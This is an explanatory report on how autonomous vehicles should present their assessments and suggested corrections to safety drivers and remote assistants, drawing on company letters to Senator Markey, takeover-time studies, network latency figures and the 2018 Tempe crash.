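# Showing a human operator an autonomous vehicle's assessment and suggested corrections

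## Who the operator is and how a message reaches them

An autonomous vehicle uses an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. The operator is the person who receives the vehicle's messages. This may be someone sitting in the vehicle, ready to take the wheel, or someone in a remote centre, which the vehicle contacts over a mobile network when its software cannot determine what to do. A message contains an assessment, which reports the vehicle's situation, state and degree of certainty. It may also contain a suggested correction, which is a change of path, speed or plan that the operator can accept or reject. The message is hard to design mainly because the operator was not driving a moment ago and may have very little time.

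### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 Edward J. Markey, a United States senator, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. His office has published the replies, which open with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), written for Aurora, a driverless truck developer. The most useful example comes from the letter by Motional, a robotaxi company. A car in a pick-up and drop-off area meets unusual traffic controls and a lane it cannot get through. It stops and sends a centre in Las Vegas a request for help, with a description of the situation and a plan for getting past. A staff member reviews the plan and approves it or proposes another, such as making two lane changes in a row to reach an outer lane instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. The car checks that the way is clear and moves off.

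The automated driving system uses sensor data to build a model of the road and plan a path through it. Before a request goes to the operator, a check in the software has to detect that the plan has run into trouble. *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (Nick, Käppler and Deml) lists faulty perception, unfamiliar situations and contradictory information among the usual causes. Its examples are roadworks that shift the lanes, a road sign with a sticker on it, an obstacle beside a solid road marking, and bad weather. The mix of causes can change quickly. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

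Companies use different criteria for when a vehicle sends a request to the operator. According to its letter, May Mobility's vehicles send one when the manoeuvre they propose may go beyond the driving behaviour that the company has approved in advance. Waymo's vehicles send one in ambiguous situations, even when the system could proceed with confidence. In both cases, the vehicle sends a request only if its system detects a possible problem. A car that misreads the stickered sign with full confidence sends nothing, so better wording in the messages can't help the operator.

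Once the check is triggered, the system assembles its assessment and software routes it to a person, who sees different information depending on the system. Zoox, another robotaxi company, shows its staff what the system sees and hears and what it intends to do next. Motional's staff get data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Nick and colleagues built a workstation with three screens. The top one played road video with the mirror views in the corners, the middle one held a dashboard, and the bottom one was a touchscreen showing the road from above with the obstacle as a blue rectangle. The dashboard showed a problem notification, the state of the connection, a satellite map, and data on the vehicle and its sensors. Eighteen people used the workstation to answer requests from six recorded scenes. Because it is a laboratory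 prototype with static dashboard content, it is better evidence of what researchers think an operator needs than of what any company shows.

Software decides which vehicle an operator helps. At Waymo, it matches each request with an available remote assistant certified for that type of request. Tesla's staff watch a queue and connect only to the vehicle that the software assigns.

The operator may reply with a simple yes, an answer to a question such as whether anyone is still in the car, a corrected label for an object, or a new path. The automated driving system then checks the reply against its current sensor data and may delay or refuse it. All seven companies make some version of this claim, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case that counts against it. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop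 sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

One exchange with the operator can lead straight to another. Waymo's letter describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, reversed to make room once the road cleared, and then followed a second suggestion to merge. Waymo also reports that its system resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers. That is reassuring about the car, but it means a Waymo operator may often be reading about a problem that no longer exists, which is a different task from releasing Motional's stationary car.

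### The four roles

Job titles are a poor guide to who does what, so it is safer to sort people by what they see, what they may do and what they are responsible for. Zoox employs "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional told the senator that it does not use remote assistance operators, but described Remote Vehicle Assistance staff who do much the same work. Nick and colleagues use *teleoperation* to cover remote driving, remote assistance and remote monitoring, while Motional and Waymo use it only for remote driving.

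| Role | Sees | May do | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road itself, continuously, from inside the vehicle | Take the controls at any moment | Watching the road and the system, and driving when the system fails |
| Remote monitor | The status of one or more vehicles, on screens | Decide that a vehicle needs help and set that help in motion | Noticing trouble |
| Remote assistant | Camera views and data from one vehicle, once its request arrives | Approve, advise or set a new goal, without steering or braking | The soundness of the advice; the system keeps the driving |
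| Remote driver | Live video and data from one vehicle | Steer, brake and accelerate from afar | The driving, for as long as the control lasts |

The safety driver has the most straightforward duty. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft testing rules (California DMV, 2025) describe a person in the driver's seat who monitors the surroundings, supervises the system and can take over immediately. Safety drivers are also used beyond early trials. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reported that all of Tesla's robotaxis in California still had them in October 2026.

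A California law, SB 1246, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and its definitions take effect in July 2028. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces, a remote assistant can give information or advice so that a trip can continue, set revised goals or tasks, and alert the system that it needs to fall back to a safe state. A remote driver brakes, steers, accelerates and shifts gear in real time. Only the remote driver has to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, so a company has a practical reason to care whether its tools count as assistance or driving.

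The remote monitor's role is harder to define. Zoox told the senator that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) denies that the company's remote assistants continuously watch any vehicle or group of vehicles, and rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. But California already requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to monitor the status of every one on public roads, and to have a remote person with "situational awareness" of them answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. Each company operating there therefore needs someone to monitor its fleet, even if that person never answers a vehicle's request.

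These roles fit loosely onto the scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a person drives with the system's help and supervises it throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person in the vehicle must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system drives only under set conditions, such as particular roads or weather, and within them it can bring itself to a safe state without human help. A Level 5 system can do this without being limited to set conditions. California counts Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Remote assistance belongs mostly with Level 4, where passengers have no duty to step in. A Level 4 vehicle may also carry a safety driver, because the level describes what the designers intend the system to do,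 regardless of who is aboard.

### What the operator knows on arrival

California's statute does not define "situational awareness." Researchers usually use the term to mean knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means, and what will happen next. For example, an operator might see a van standing in the lane with its hazard lights on, understand that it is making a delivery and will not move for some minutes, and expect someone to step out from behind it with a parcel. A single camera image is a fairly easy way to show an operator what is around the vehicle, but it may convey little about what that means or what will happen next.

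A remote assistant who connects after the car has stopped has none of the history that a driver would have. Someone driving up to that van would have seen it pull in, would know that a cyclist she overtook a hundred metres back is about to appear on her right, and would have a feel for how wet the road is. At Waymo, the interaction typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to a pool and takes a request from another vehicle, so there is little chance to understand one scene before the next. Nick and colleagues note more generally that remote operators must assess situations and make decisions with limited visual and contextual information.

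In their experiment, participants tended to take longer the first time they saw a scene with pedestrians, cyclists or other vulnerable road users, and they replied faster as the session went on. The study cannot separate the effect of learning the scenes from that of learning the workstation, because each participant saw the same six scenes three times, once with each way of replying.

The safety driver, by contrast, has been in the vehicle for the whole approach and can look out of the window. But she may not have been watching closely, since she isn't steering and can let her attention drift without immediately losing control of the car.

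Over-reliance means following the machine's advice, or its silence, without adequate checking. A remote assistant who has approved thirty sound plans since the start of the shift may approve the thirty-first at a glance because it looks like the others, and miss the fire hose lying across the proposed path. Operators who know little about the scene are the most tempted to rely on a suggested correction and the least able to check it.

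The operator does not have to answer instantly because a vehicle that cannot continue its trip enters a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state. If nobody responds to a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if the connection drops, and stay put until field staff arrive if the remote centre cannot solve the problem. By the companies' account, avoiding a crash should therefore never depend on a quick reply, and connection delay matters less than it would for remote driving. Markey's staff object that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance in a situation it has just failed to resolve.

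Some risk remains after a vehicle stops, because a car standing in a live lane is a hazard. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) reported that California passed SB 1246 after robotaxis stood in the street, interfered with police scenes or held up traffic. An operator with a stopped vehicle is therefore still under some pressure, though less than one with a moving vehicle.

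### Which companies let a person drive from afar

Six of the seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) told Markey that their remote staff do not drive. Aurora and May Mobility made the strongest statements, saying that their designs give remote staff no access to steering, braking or acceleration. Waymo, however, has built a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can use it to prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo describes this as a safeguard separate from remote driving and reported in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. The tool is still close to remote driving, since a person decides from afar when the car moves and roughly where.

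Tesla is the exception. Its remote staff mostly advise, but they can also send discrete commands: a short nudge forward or back, a new waypoint, a system reboot, or a door lock. They may take direct control when everything else has failed. According to Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026, staff can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. In another answer in the same letter, Tesla states that direct control begins only from a standstill. Tesla says the purpose of direct control is to move a badly placed car promptly instead of waiting for a first responder or company employee.

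All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions of their practice. Waymo's account has some outside support, because the certification body TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and examined, among other things, whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often remote staff step in.

The division between Tesla and the rest has held since March, at least for Waymo; Infobae drew the same contrast between the two companies in October. The crash record, however, has changed. In May 2026, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described newly unredacted reports to the federal road safety regulator showing two collisions in Austin with a remote driver in control. The count had reached five by the regulator's September release, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded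 in the US during remote control*, which drew on the trade site Electrek. In the two newest crashes, both in August, cars hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph and a dumpster at about 1 mph. Another car hit a tree stump in Houston in May, and the January 2026 crash in Austin involved a construction barrier at 9 mph.

The earliest of the five collisions, in July 2025, is the most relevant to what an operator knows. A safety monitor in the car could not get it moving and requested help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Unlike the monitor, the remote driver could not see the kerb and fence directly, which may or may not have caused the crash. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate or say whether a car in the same situation would have done better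 if the operator had only given it advice.

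## How much time the operator has

The operator's time budget runs from the moment the vehicle could send a message to the last moment at which a reply still helps. In that time, data has to travel from the vehicle to the operator, who has to notice the request, read it, look at the scene, decide and act, and the reply has to travel back. If those steps together take longer than the time budget, better wording or layout won't make the message useful.

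### The sum for a moving car

A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) covers about 117 m in the 7.5 s a remote assistant might take to respond. That time is the sum of round, illustrative figures: 0.25 s for the car's data to reach her, 1 s to notice the request, 3 s to read it, 2 s to look at the scene, 1 s to decide and press a button, and 0.25 s for her reply to return.

Braking is much quicker. A car that slows at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so hard braking at 6 m/s² stops this one in about 20 m. If a mattress lies in the lane 60 m ahead, the automated driving system can stop well short of it. If the car kept going while it waited for advice, it would be 57 m past the mattress when the advice arrived.

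The same two quantities determine how much time the operator has to respond to any fixed obstacle. If the system detects the obstacle at a distance *D* and the car holds its speed, the operator has *D*/*v* − *v*/2*a* seconds before it is too late to stop by braking hard. At 35 mph the second term is 1.3 s, so an obstacle detected 100 m away leaves about 5 s. To give the operator the full 7.5 s, the system would need to detect the obstacle 137 m away at 35 mph and about 316 m away at 70 mph. At twice the speed, the car travels twice as far while the operator thinks and needs four times the distance to stop.

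A remote assistant therefore can't prevent a collision with something that has just appeared. Her advice is useful when the problem is visible from far away, or when the car has already slowed or stopped.

### How fast people in the vehicle respond

A safety driver doesn't need a network, so the two data steps don't apply. Most of the evidence on the remaining steps comes from experiments on takeover requests, in which someone who has been reading, watching a video or sitting idle has to resume driving. Researchers usually report the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines this as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Takeover time therefore includes noticing, looking, deciding and acting.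 It probably includes very little reading, since a takeover request is often only a sound, a symbol or a vibration.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

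Some of the variation has obvious causes. In comparisons within the same study, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 s longer on average, and drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over. They responded 1.41 s faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although five or fewer studies support that comparison. Telling drivers the hazard's location made almost no difference to their mean time, but this result doesn't show whether it improved what they did next.

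Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of the takeover time, so each factor acts as a multiplier. The baseline is 2.15 s, for an urgent situation with an audible request and a driver who is looking at something else but has free hands. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and having to account for traffic multiplies it by 1.20. The model therefore predicts about 3.3 s for a driver holding a phone in traffic, or about 5.2 s if the situation is not urgent.

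Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time because they use it to check the mirrors, look around or shift in the seat, not because they are less able to drive. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 studies with this pattern. As Zhang and colleagues recount, mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 s for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 s, so drivers used roughly 40% to 50% of the available time. A short mean takeover time may only mean that the experimenters gave drivers little time.

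Eriksson and Stanton then ran an experiment without time pressure. Twenty-six drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until it prompted them to resume control. They took substantially longer than drivers in published studies, and those reading the newspaper were slower and more variable. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports times from 1.9 to 25.7 s in simulated driving at 70 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 59 m in the shortest time and about 800 m in the longest.

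The slowest driver was in no danger and may well have kept reading before she responded, so her 25.7 s is poor evidence of how quickly she could have taken over in an emergency. It is better evidence for planned handovers, such as one before a motorway exit. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reported the researchers' warning against using studies of critical situations to set the lead time for routine handovers.

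Nearly all of these numbers come from driving simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s, and the overall average was 1.14 s, less than half the simulator average. Drivers may not hurry in a simulator because they feel safe, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the two groups were probably also doing different things when the request came. A safety driver whose job is to watch the road should be closer to the manufacturers' average. If she has stopped watching, the simulator studies of distracted drivers are a better guide.

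### Why the slow responses matter most

Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most people responding within a few seconds and a minority taking much longer. A time budget based on the average driver will be too short for many of the slower ones, who are the most likely to crash.

The preprint of the Liang review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), lists a 2018 simulator study in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. If the individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, half of those drivers would respond within 4.0 s, but one in twenty would need more than 7.8 s and one in a hundred more than 10.3 s. A time limit of 7 s, well above the mean, would still be too short for about 8% of them. At 35 mph, the average driver would travel 68 m before responding, and the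 slowest one in a hundred at least 160 m. The situation in that study was not urgent, so some of these drivers could have responded faster if necessary.

Across conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean response time and its standard deviation, so whatever slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. Their averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes the published means too low. A driver who has fallen asleep, for example, may not appear in any of these distributions. For reasons like these, they say their data cannot support a general rule about how much time is safe.

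*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* nevertheless describes 2.72 s as generally considered the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely. The figure is an average of averages, so it is a poor minimum. The paper's own road measurements are more useful. In tests at the limits of two cars' steering systems, takeover requests came on average 0.56 s before one car left its lane and 0.47 s before the other did. Even the shortest mean takeover time in the meta-analysis, 0.69 s, is longer than either.

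Recommended time budgets vary accordingly, from 5 to 15 s in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, and most experimenters have adopted 7 s. The appropriate budget depends on speed, since a vehicle travels farther in 7 s at 80 mph than at 50 mph. It may also depend on age, as older people in one study preferred 45 s to 15 s.

Too much time can also make outcomes worse. Drivers who get a request long before anything looks wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and outcomes as an inverted U. Outcomes improve as the budget grows past the time the driver needs, then worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long. They propose that the vehicle predict how long each driver will take in the current situation and add a small buffer. This is sensible if the prediction is good, but drivers whose response time it gets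 wrong bear most of the risk. Liang and colleagues say the approach needs further investigation.

### Hands on the wheel

A driver can grab the wheel within a second without knowing why the car requested a takeover. Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first input, which may be a turn in the wrong direction or a sudden press of the brake. Several studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely, when the time budget was short or they were mentally occupied.

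In the 2013 experiment that popularized the 7-second budget, drivers at 120 km/h took over after an average of 2.89 s, with more than four seconds left. But as Liang and colleagues point out, the experimenters reported that these drivers had low situation awareness, so although they took over in time, they didn't know enough about what was around them.

A 2024 study in the same tabulation tested time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 s at 60 km/h, close to the speed in the worked sum. The mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s. Drivers acted at about the same time with 15 s as with 7 s. The researchers still recommended 15 s, so their reason was something other than getting drivers to touch the controls sooner.

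The phase after that first touch can take even longer. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls this phase stabilisation, in which the driver has to resolve the situation that led to the request and then carry on driving. It cites a study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Two other research groups found stabilisation almost impossible in some situations and recommended that the car stop by itself without asking anyone.

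The speed of an operator's reply to a suggested correction is therefore weak evidence that the operator understood the scene. A remote assistant who approves a plan after 1.5 s may be an expert or may not have looked. To find out which, researchers have to check what she knew or whether she would have rejected a bad plan.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system, and one safety driver was aboard. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and its inward-facing camera. The time of the alert comes from Streetsblog USA's *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), which drew on documents from the investigation.

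| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has been travelling at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the console, where her phone is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Software determines that a collision is imminent; by design it does not brake hard and relies on the safety driver | Is looking down |
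| About 1 | Continues without emergency braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds the alert | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian | Brakes only after the impact |

At 39 mph the car covered about 3.5 m between the alert and the impact, so no change to the alert's wording, colour or tone could have helped. The safety driver began to steer 0.18 s after the alert, which is too quick to be a response to it. She had looked up almost a second before she turned the wheel, and was more likely reacting to what she saw then.

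The gap between 1.2 s and 0.2 s is the worst part of the design. For that second, the system depended on an operator it had not yet alerted. Uber's software didn't apply emergency braking when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving. A car doing 39 mph covers about 21 m in 1.2 s. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 6 m/s² over that distance would have slowed it to around 16 mph. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual impact speed would have been higher, but still far below 39 mph.

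An earlier alert might have saved the pedestrian. At 45 mph, an alert at first detection, 5.6 s before impact, would have left about 3.9 s before it was too late to brake hard. That is longer than the average takeover time but shorter than many distracted drivers need. However, the system did not yet predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, and drivers would soon learn to ignore alarms if the car sounded one for every object it couldn't classify. Slowing down while the classification kept changing would have been a better response, because it doesn't depend on a human and gives everyone more time to react.

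The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A driver watching the road would have had nearly six seconds, while the actual driver, who depended on the car's message, had a fifth of a second. The NTSB called the actual driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for removing the second person from the car.

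### How long data takes to reach a remote operator

Latency is the delay in carrying data between vehicle and operator. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected latency figures from the seven companies in early 2026, with one-way averages from 100 ms to at least 300 ms. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 ms and Nuro 200 ms. Waymo reported 150 ms for its staff in the United States and 250 ms for those overseas. Motional reported 300 ms from the car to the centre and 80 ms back, presumably because video contains much more data than a reply. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

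Fewer companies supplied a worst case. May Mobility's was 500 ms, several times its average, and Zoox's was 333 ms. As with takeover times, the slow cases matter more than the typical ones, but these figures are hard to compare because each company defines its own worst case.

Markey's staff compared these numbers with a research finding that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. This often-cited threshold applies only to remote driving. Neumeier (2019), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, takes 300 ms as the delay that people tolerated in a user study and subtracts 50 ms for sensors and actuators, which leaves a maximum of 250 ms. His requirements assume a steering command every 10 ms. Since he allows for the equipment at both ends, the 300 ms seems to cover the whole loop from camera to wheels. If so, a company's one-way average is only part of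 the delay that should be compared with the threshold.

A remote driver is sensitive to delay because she steers by continuous correction. When she sees the car drift towards the kerb, she turns the wheel and watches for the result. With a delay, she is correcting a drift from a moment ago and can't yet see the effect of her last correction, so she can easily steer too much. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) attributes high workload and more errors to this continuous steering and pedal input, combined with a reduced sense of the surroundings and a transmission delay. Researchers still test delays of 300 ms. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) put 25 people in a driving simulator with either 100 or 300 ms of added latency and with good or poor video.

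On public roads, latency is only one source of late reactions. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed more than 14,000 km of remote driving in Las Vegas by 25 trainees of the company Vay, where Hans works. A safety driver had to step in 183 times because of the remote driver's performance, or about once every 78 km, at an average speed of only 13 mph. The reasons included braking too late for signs and failing to stop in time when a light turned red. Interventions fell steeply over each trainee's first 400 km. Practice doesn't reduce latency, so inexperience must explain a good part of the early errors, although some trainees may also have learned to allow for the delay.

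Vay's system also has a fallback for a bad connection. Latency above a set threshold, for example, can trigger a minimal risk condition (Hans and Adamy, 2025, *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*), which makes sense for a car that a person is steering.

In remote assistance, a delay of 250 ms in each direction adds half a second to an exchange that lasts several seconds, and the automated driving system makes all the corrections in the meantime. Markey's staff say that no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. A single threshold would be hard to set because the dangerous latency depends on what the assistant is being asked. A quarter of a second hardly matters when she is confirming a road closure, but it could matter if she is telling the car to pull out into a gap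 in traffic, which is a good reason to leave that decision to the car.

### How long a remote operator takes to understand the scene

The human part of the delay is larger, and much less information about it is public. In letters sent in February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked how long it takes for a human to begin interacting after the vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to carry out the human's input. The findings it later published compare latencies in milliseconds but give no figure for how long the staff took. Waymo has stated that an interaction typically lasts seconds, which could mean three seconds or thirty.

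Takeover studies of drivers are a rough substitute for studies of remote assistants. A remote assistant should be faster than those drivers in some ways because she is at her desk expecting requests, has nothing in her hands, and has answered many requests before. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, in addition to the one-second gain from having already done one takeover. But the remote assistant hasn't seen what led up to the request and often comes straight from helping another vehicle, which should slow her down.

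These effects oppose each other, and we can't tell from the takeover data which is larger. They probably balance out in simple scenes, such as a cone in an empty lane. In busy scenes, the remote assistant probably falls behind, which would fit the slower first replies in the experiment by Nick and colleagues.

### The sum again

At an assumed four words a second, the operator reads a twelve-word message in 3 s, the figure used in the original sum. That rate is a guess for an operator who has no reason to reread. An unfamiliar term or an ambiguous phrase would slow her down.

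The table below replaces the other values with measured ones where possible. The second column is for a safety driver and uses the mean takeover time from the meta-analysis. The third is for a remote assistant and uses Motional's latencies with the same human response time, which comes from people in vehicles. The last is a slow case that uses May Mobility's worst latency in both directions and the response time that one in twenty of the older readers would exceed.

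| Step | First estimate | Safety driver, average | Remote assistant, average | Remote assistant, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data out | 0.25 s | none | 0.30 s | 0.50 s |
| Reading twelve words | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Noticing, looking, deciding and acting | 4 s | 2.7 s | 2.7 s | 7.8 s |
| Data back | 0.25 s | none | 0.08 s | 0.50 s |
| **Total** | **7.5 s** | **5.7 s** | **6.1 s** | **11.8 s** |
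| Distance at a steady 35 mph | 117 m | 89 m | 95 m | 184 m |

Any wait for a free operator comes on top.

Network latency is a small part of every total, about 6% in the average remote case and 8% in the slow one. Halving Motional's latency would save 0.2 s, while cutting three words from the message would save about 0.75 s, or 12 m of travel. The operator is the largest source of variation, so an average is a poor estimate of how long an operator will take on a bad day.

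A stationary car waits just as long for the operator's reply but covers no distance in that time. It has no deadline for braking, so the time available depends on how long it can reasonably stay where it is. That may be many minutes in a parking bay but very short in a live lane. A following car travelling at 35 mph that is 117 m behind when the request is sent will reach the stationary car at the same time as the reply.

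Everything else in the scene keeps moving too. A cyclist at 5 m/s travels 37.5 m in 7.5 s. If the operator bases her answer on a still picture from the moment of the request, the cyclist could be alongside the car by the time it moves off. With live video, her information is only as old as the time since she last looked, plus the time she takes to decide, act and send the reply. With the illustrative values, this is about 1.5 s, in which the cyclist travels about 7.5 m. Live video therefore makes her information much less out of date, even though she responds no faster. The car still has to check the scene again before it acts on her answer, because of the remaining delay.

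A moving car can also brake to a stop while it waits for a reply. If it starts braking gently at 2 m/s² when it sends the request, it stops after 7.8 s, about when the reply arrives in the first estimate. It travels 61 m, about half the distance it would have covered at a steady speed. In the slow case, the only consequence is that the car stands still for another four seconds, provided that the traffic behind has also slowed. The obstacle then sets no deadline for the assistant, and if the answer comes early, the car can speed up again with little time lost.

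### Which decisions fit which time budget

The bands below are a judgement based on these figures, and a company would have to test them with its own vehicles and staff. They allow for slow operators, so some people will do more in the time than the table suggests.

| Time budget | What the operator can decide | What the vehicle has to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 s | Nothing | Brake or steer by itself |
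| 1 to 3 s | A safety driver who is already watching can brake or steer around something she has seen; there is no time to read | Start braking, and alert her with a sound or vibration |
| 3 to 8 s | A safety driver who has looked away can often take over in a simple situation; a few words are the most she can read | Keep slowing, and be able to stop if she does nothing |
| 8 to 15 s | A safety driver can read a short message and take over; a remote assistant can answer one yes-or-no question about something plainly visible | Slow gently and stop if no reply comes |
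| 15 s to a minute | A safety driver can prepare for a planned handover; a remote assistant can compare a suggested correction with the scene and reject it | Keep the video live, and check the reply against current sensor data |
| Stopped in a live lane | A remote assistant can approve a short move to a safer place and leave the rest of the problem until the car is there | Check that the way is clear before moving |
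| Stopped out of traffic, with minutes to spare | A remote assistant can draw a new path, correct a label, speak to passengers or call field staff | Stay put |

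## What to say about the machine's assessment

At the assumed reading rate of four words a second, each short phrase added to a message takes the operator about a second to read. A phrase is worth including only if it could change what she does. An operator choosing between "go" and "wait" gains nothing from the oil temperature, however accurate it is.

The table lists six things the operator could be shown, with the decisions each one serves. The pairings are a matter of judgement, and some have better evidence than others.

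| Content | Decision it serves | When it adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Why the vehicle stopped or sent a request | Whether it needs help at all, and what kind | The cause is obvious on camera, such as a closed barrier |
| What it has detected | Whether to correct a label or reject a plan based on it | The plan doesn't depend on the object |
| How long it has waited | Which request to answer first, and when to suspect a fault | Only one request is open and the vehicle is out of traffic |
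| How certain it is | How thoroughly to check before agreeing | Every request comes with about the same certainty |
| What it will do next | Whether to approve, object or leave it alone | The vehicle always stays put until she replies |
| How old the information is | Whether to act on it or look again | The video is live and the text updates with it |

A safety driver can use much less of this than a remote assistant. She can see the road for herself and may have only a few seconds, so the reason and its location are probably the most she can take in.

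### What people ask for

Designers can choose the content by asking prospective operators. Graf (2024), in *Far Out*, describes how he and Heinrich Hussmann did this in two rounds. They first interviewed 18 IT professionals from the car industry at a simulated remote-driving workstation. While the screen was still off, each participant described what they expected to see. They then drove the car using its video and said what else they wanted. Their answers produced 80 requirements in 12 categories, from tyre pressure to debris on the road.

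In the second round, ten people sorted the 80 requirements for a car blocked by an obstacle at a junction, and kept 20. By the published counts, objects and obstacles averaged 4.7 out of 5 for importance, and an all-round camera view 4.6. "Vehicle issues", the category that would include the reason for a request, averaged 4.0. The state of the connection averaged 2.8, and task objectives such as deadlines and priorities 2.0. The reliability of the vehicle's detections was among the 80 requirements but not the 20 they kept.

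Several of the 20 are whole categories, so the cut from 80 to 20 is less drastic than it sounds. The bigger weakness is that none of the participants had ever controlled an autonomous vehicle remotely, so they were partly guessing what the job requires. They also imagined themselves as remote drivers, who need more detail about the vehicle than remote assistants do.

For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts, each with at least a year in teleoperation, to rate 57 display elements as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at each stage of an intervention. Four rated the elements for remote assistance and five for remote driving. For the stage when the remote assistant is guiding the vehicle, the remote assistance group all gave a 2 to the video, the vehicle's speed, who has control and the control method. The vehicle's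 predicted path averaged 1.75, the system's confidence 0.75 and an explanation 0.50. The last two fell below the threshold for inclusion in the display that the researchers then designed.

Remote assistants may still need a reason, because the experts were rating only what the screen should show permanently, and the task excluded brief notices such as warnings. The remote-driving group also rated an explanation 1.40 and confidence 1.20 at the moment of transition, but only 0.60 and 0.40 once the person was driving. This makes sense if a reason is useful on arrival and becomes clutter afterwards. The numbers are fragile, though, because with four raters, one person changing a score from 0 to 2 moves the average by half a point.

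Schrank, Walocha and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center split the information into two stages in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (2024). A new request shows the vehicle's identity, the issue and the vehicle's position. Once the remote assistant accepts it, she also sees the latest video, a map, details of the vehicle's technical state and a suggested action. Thirty-four people with the engineering background that German law requires for this job tried the workplace on three kinds of request: the vehicle had stopped for a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, or the road was closed.

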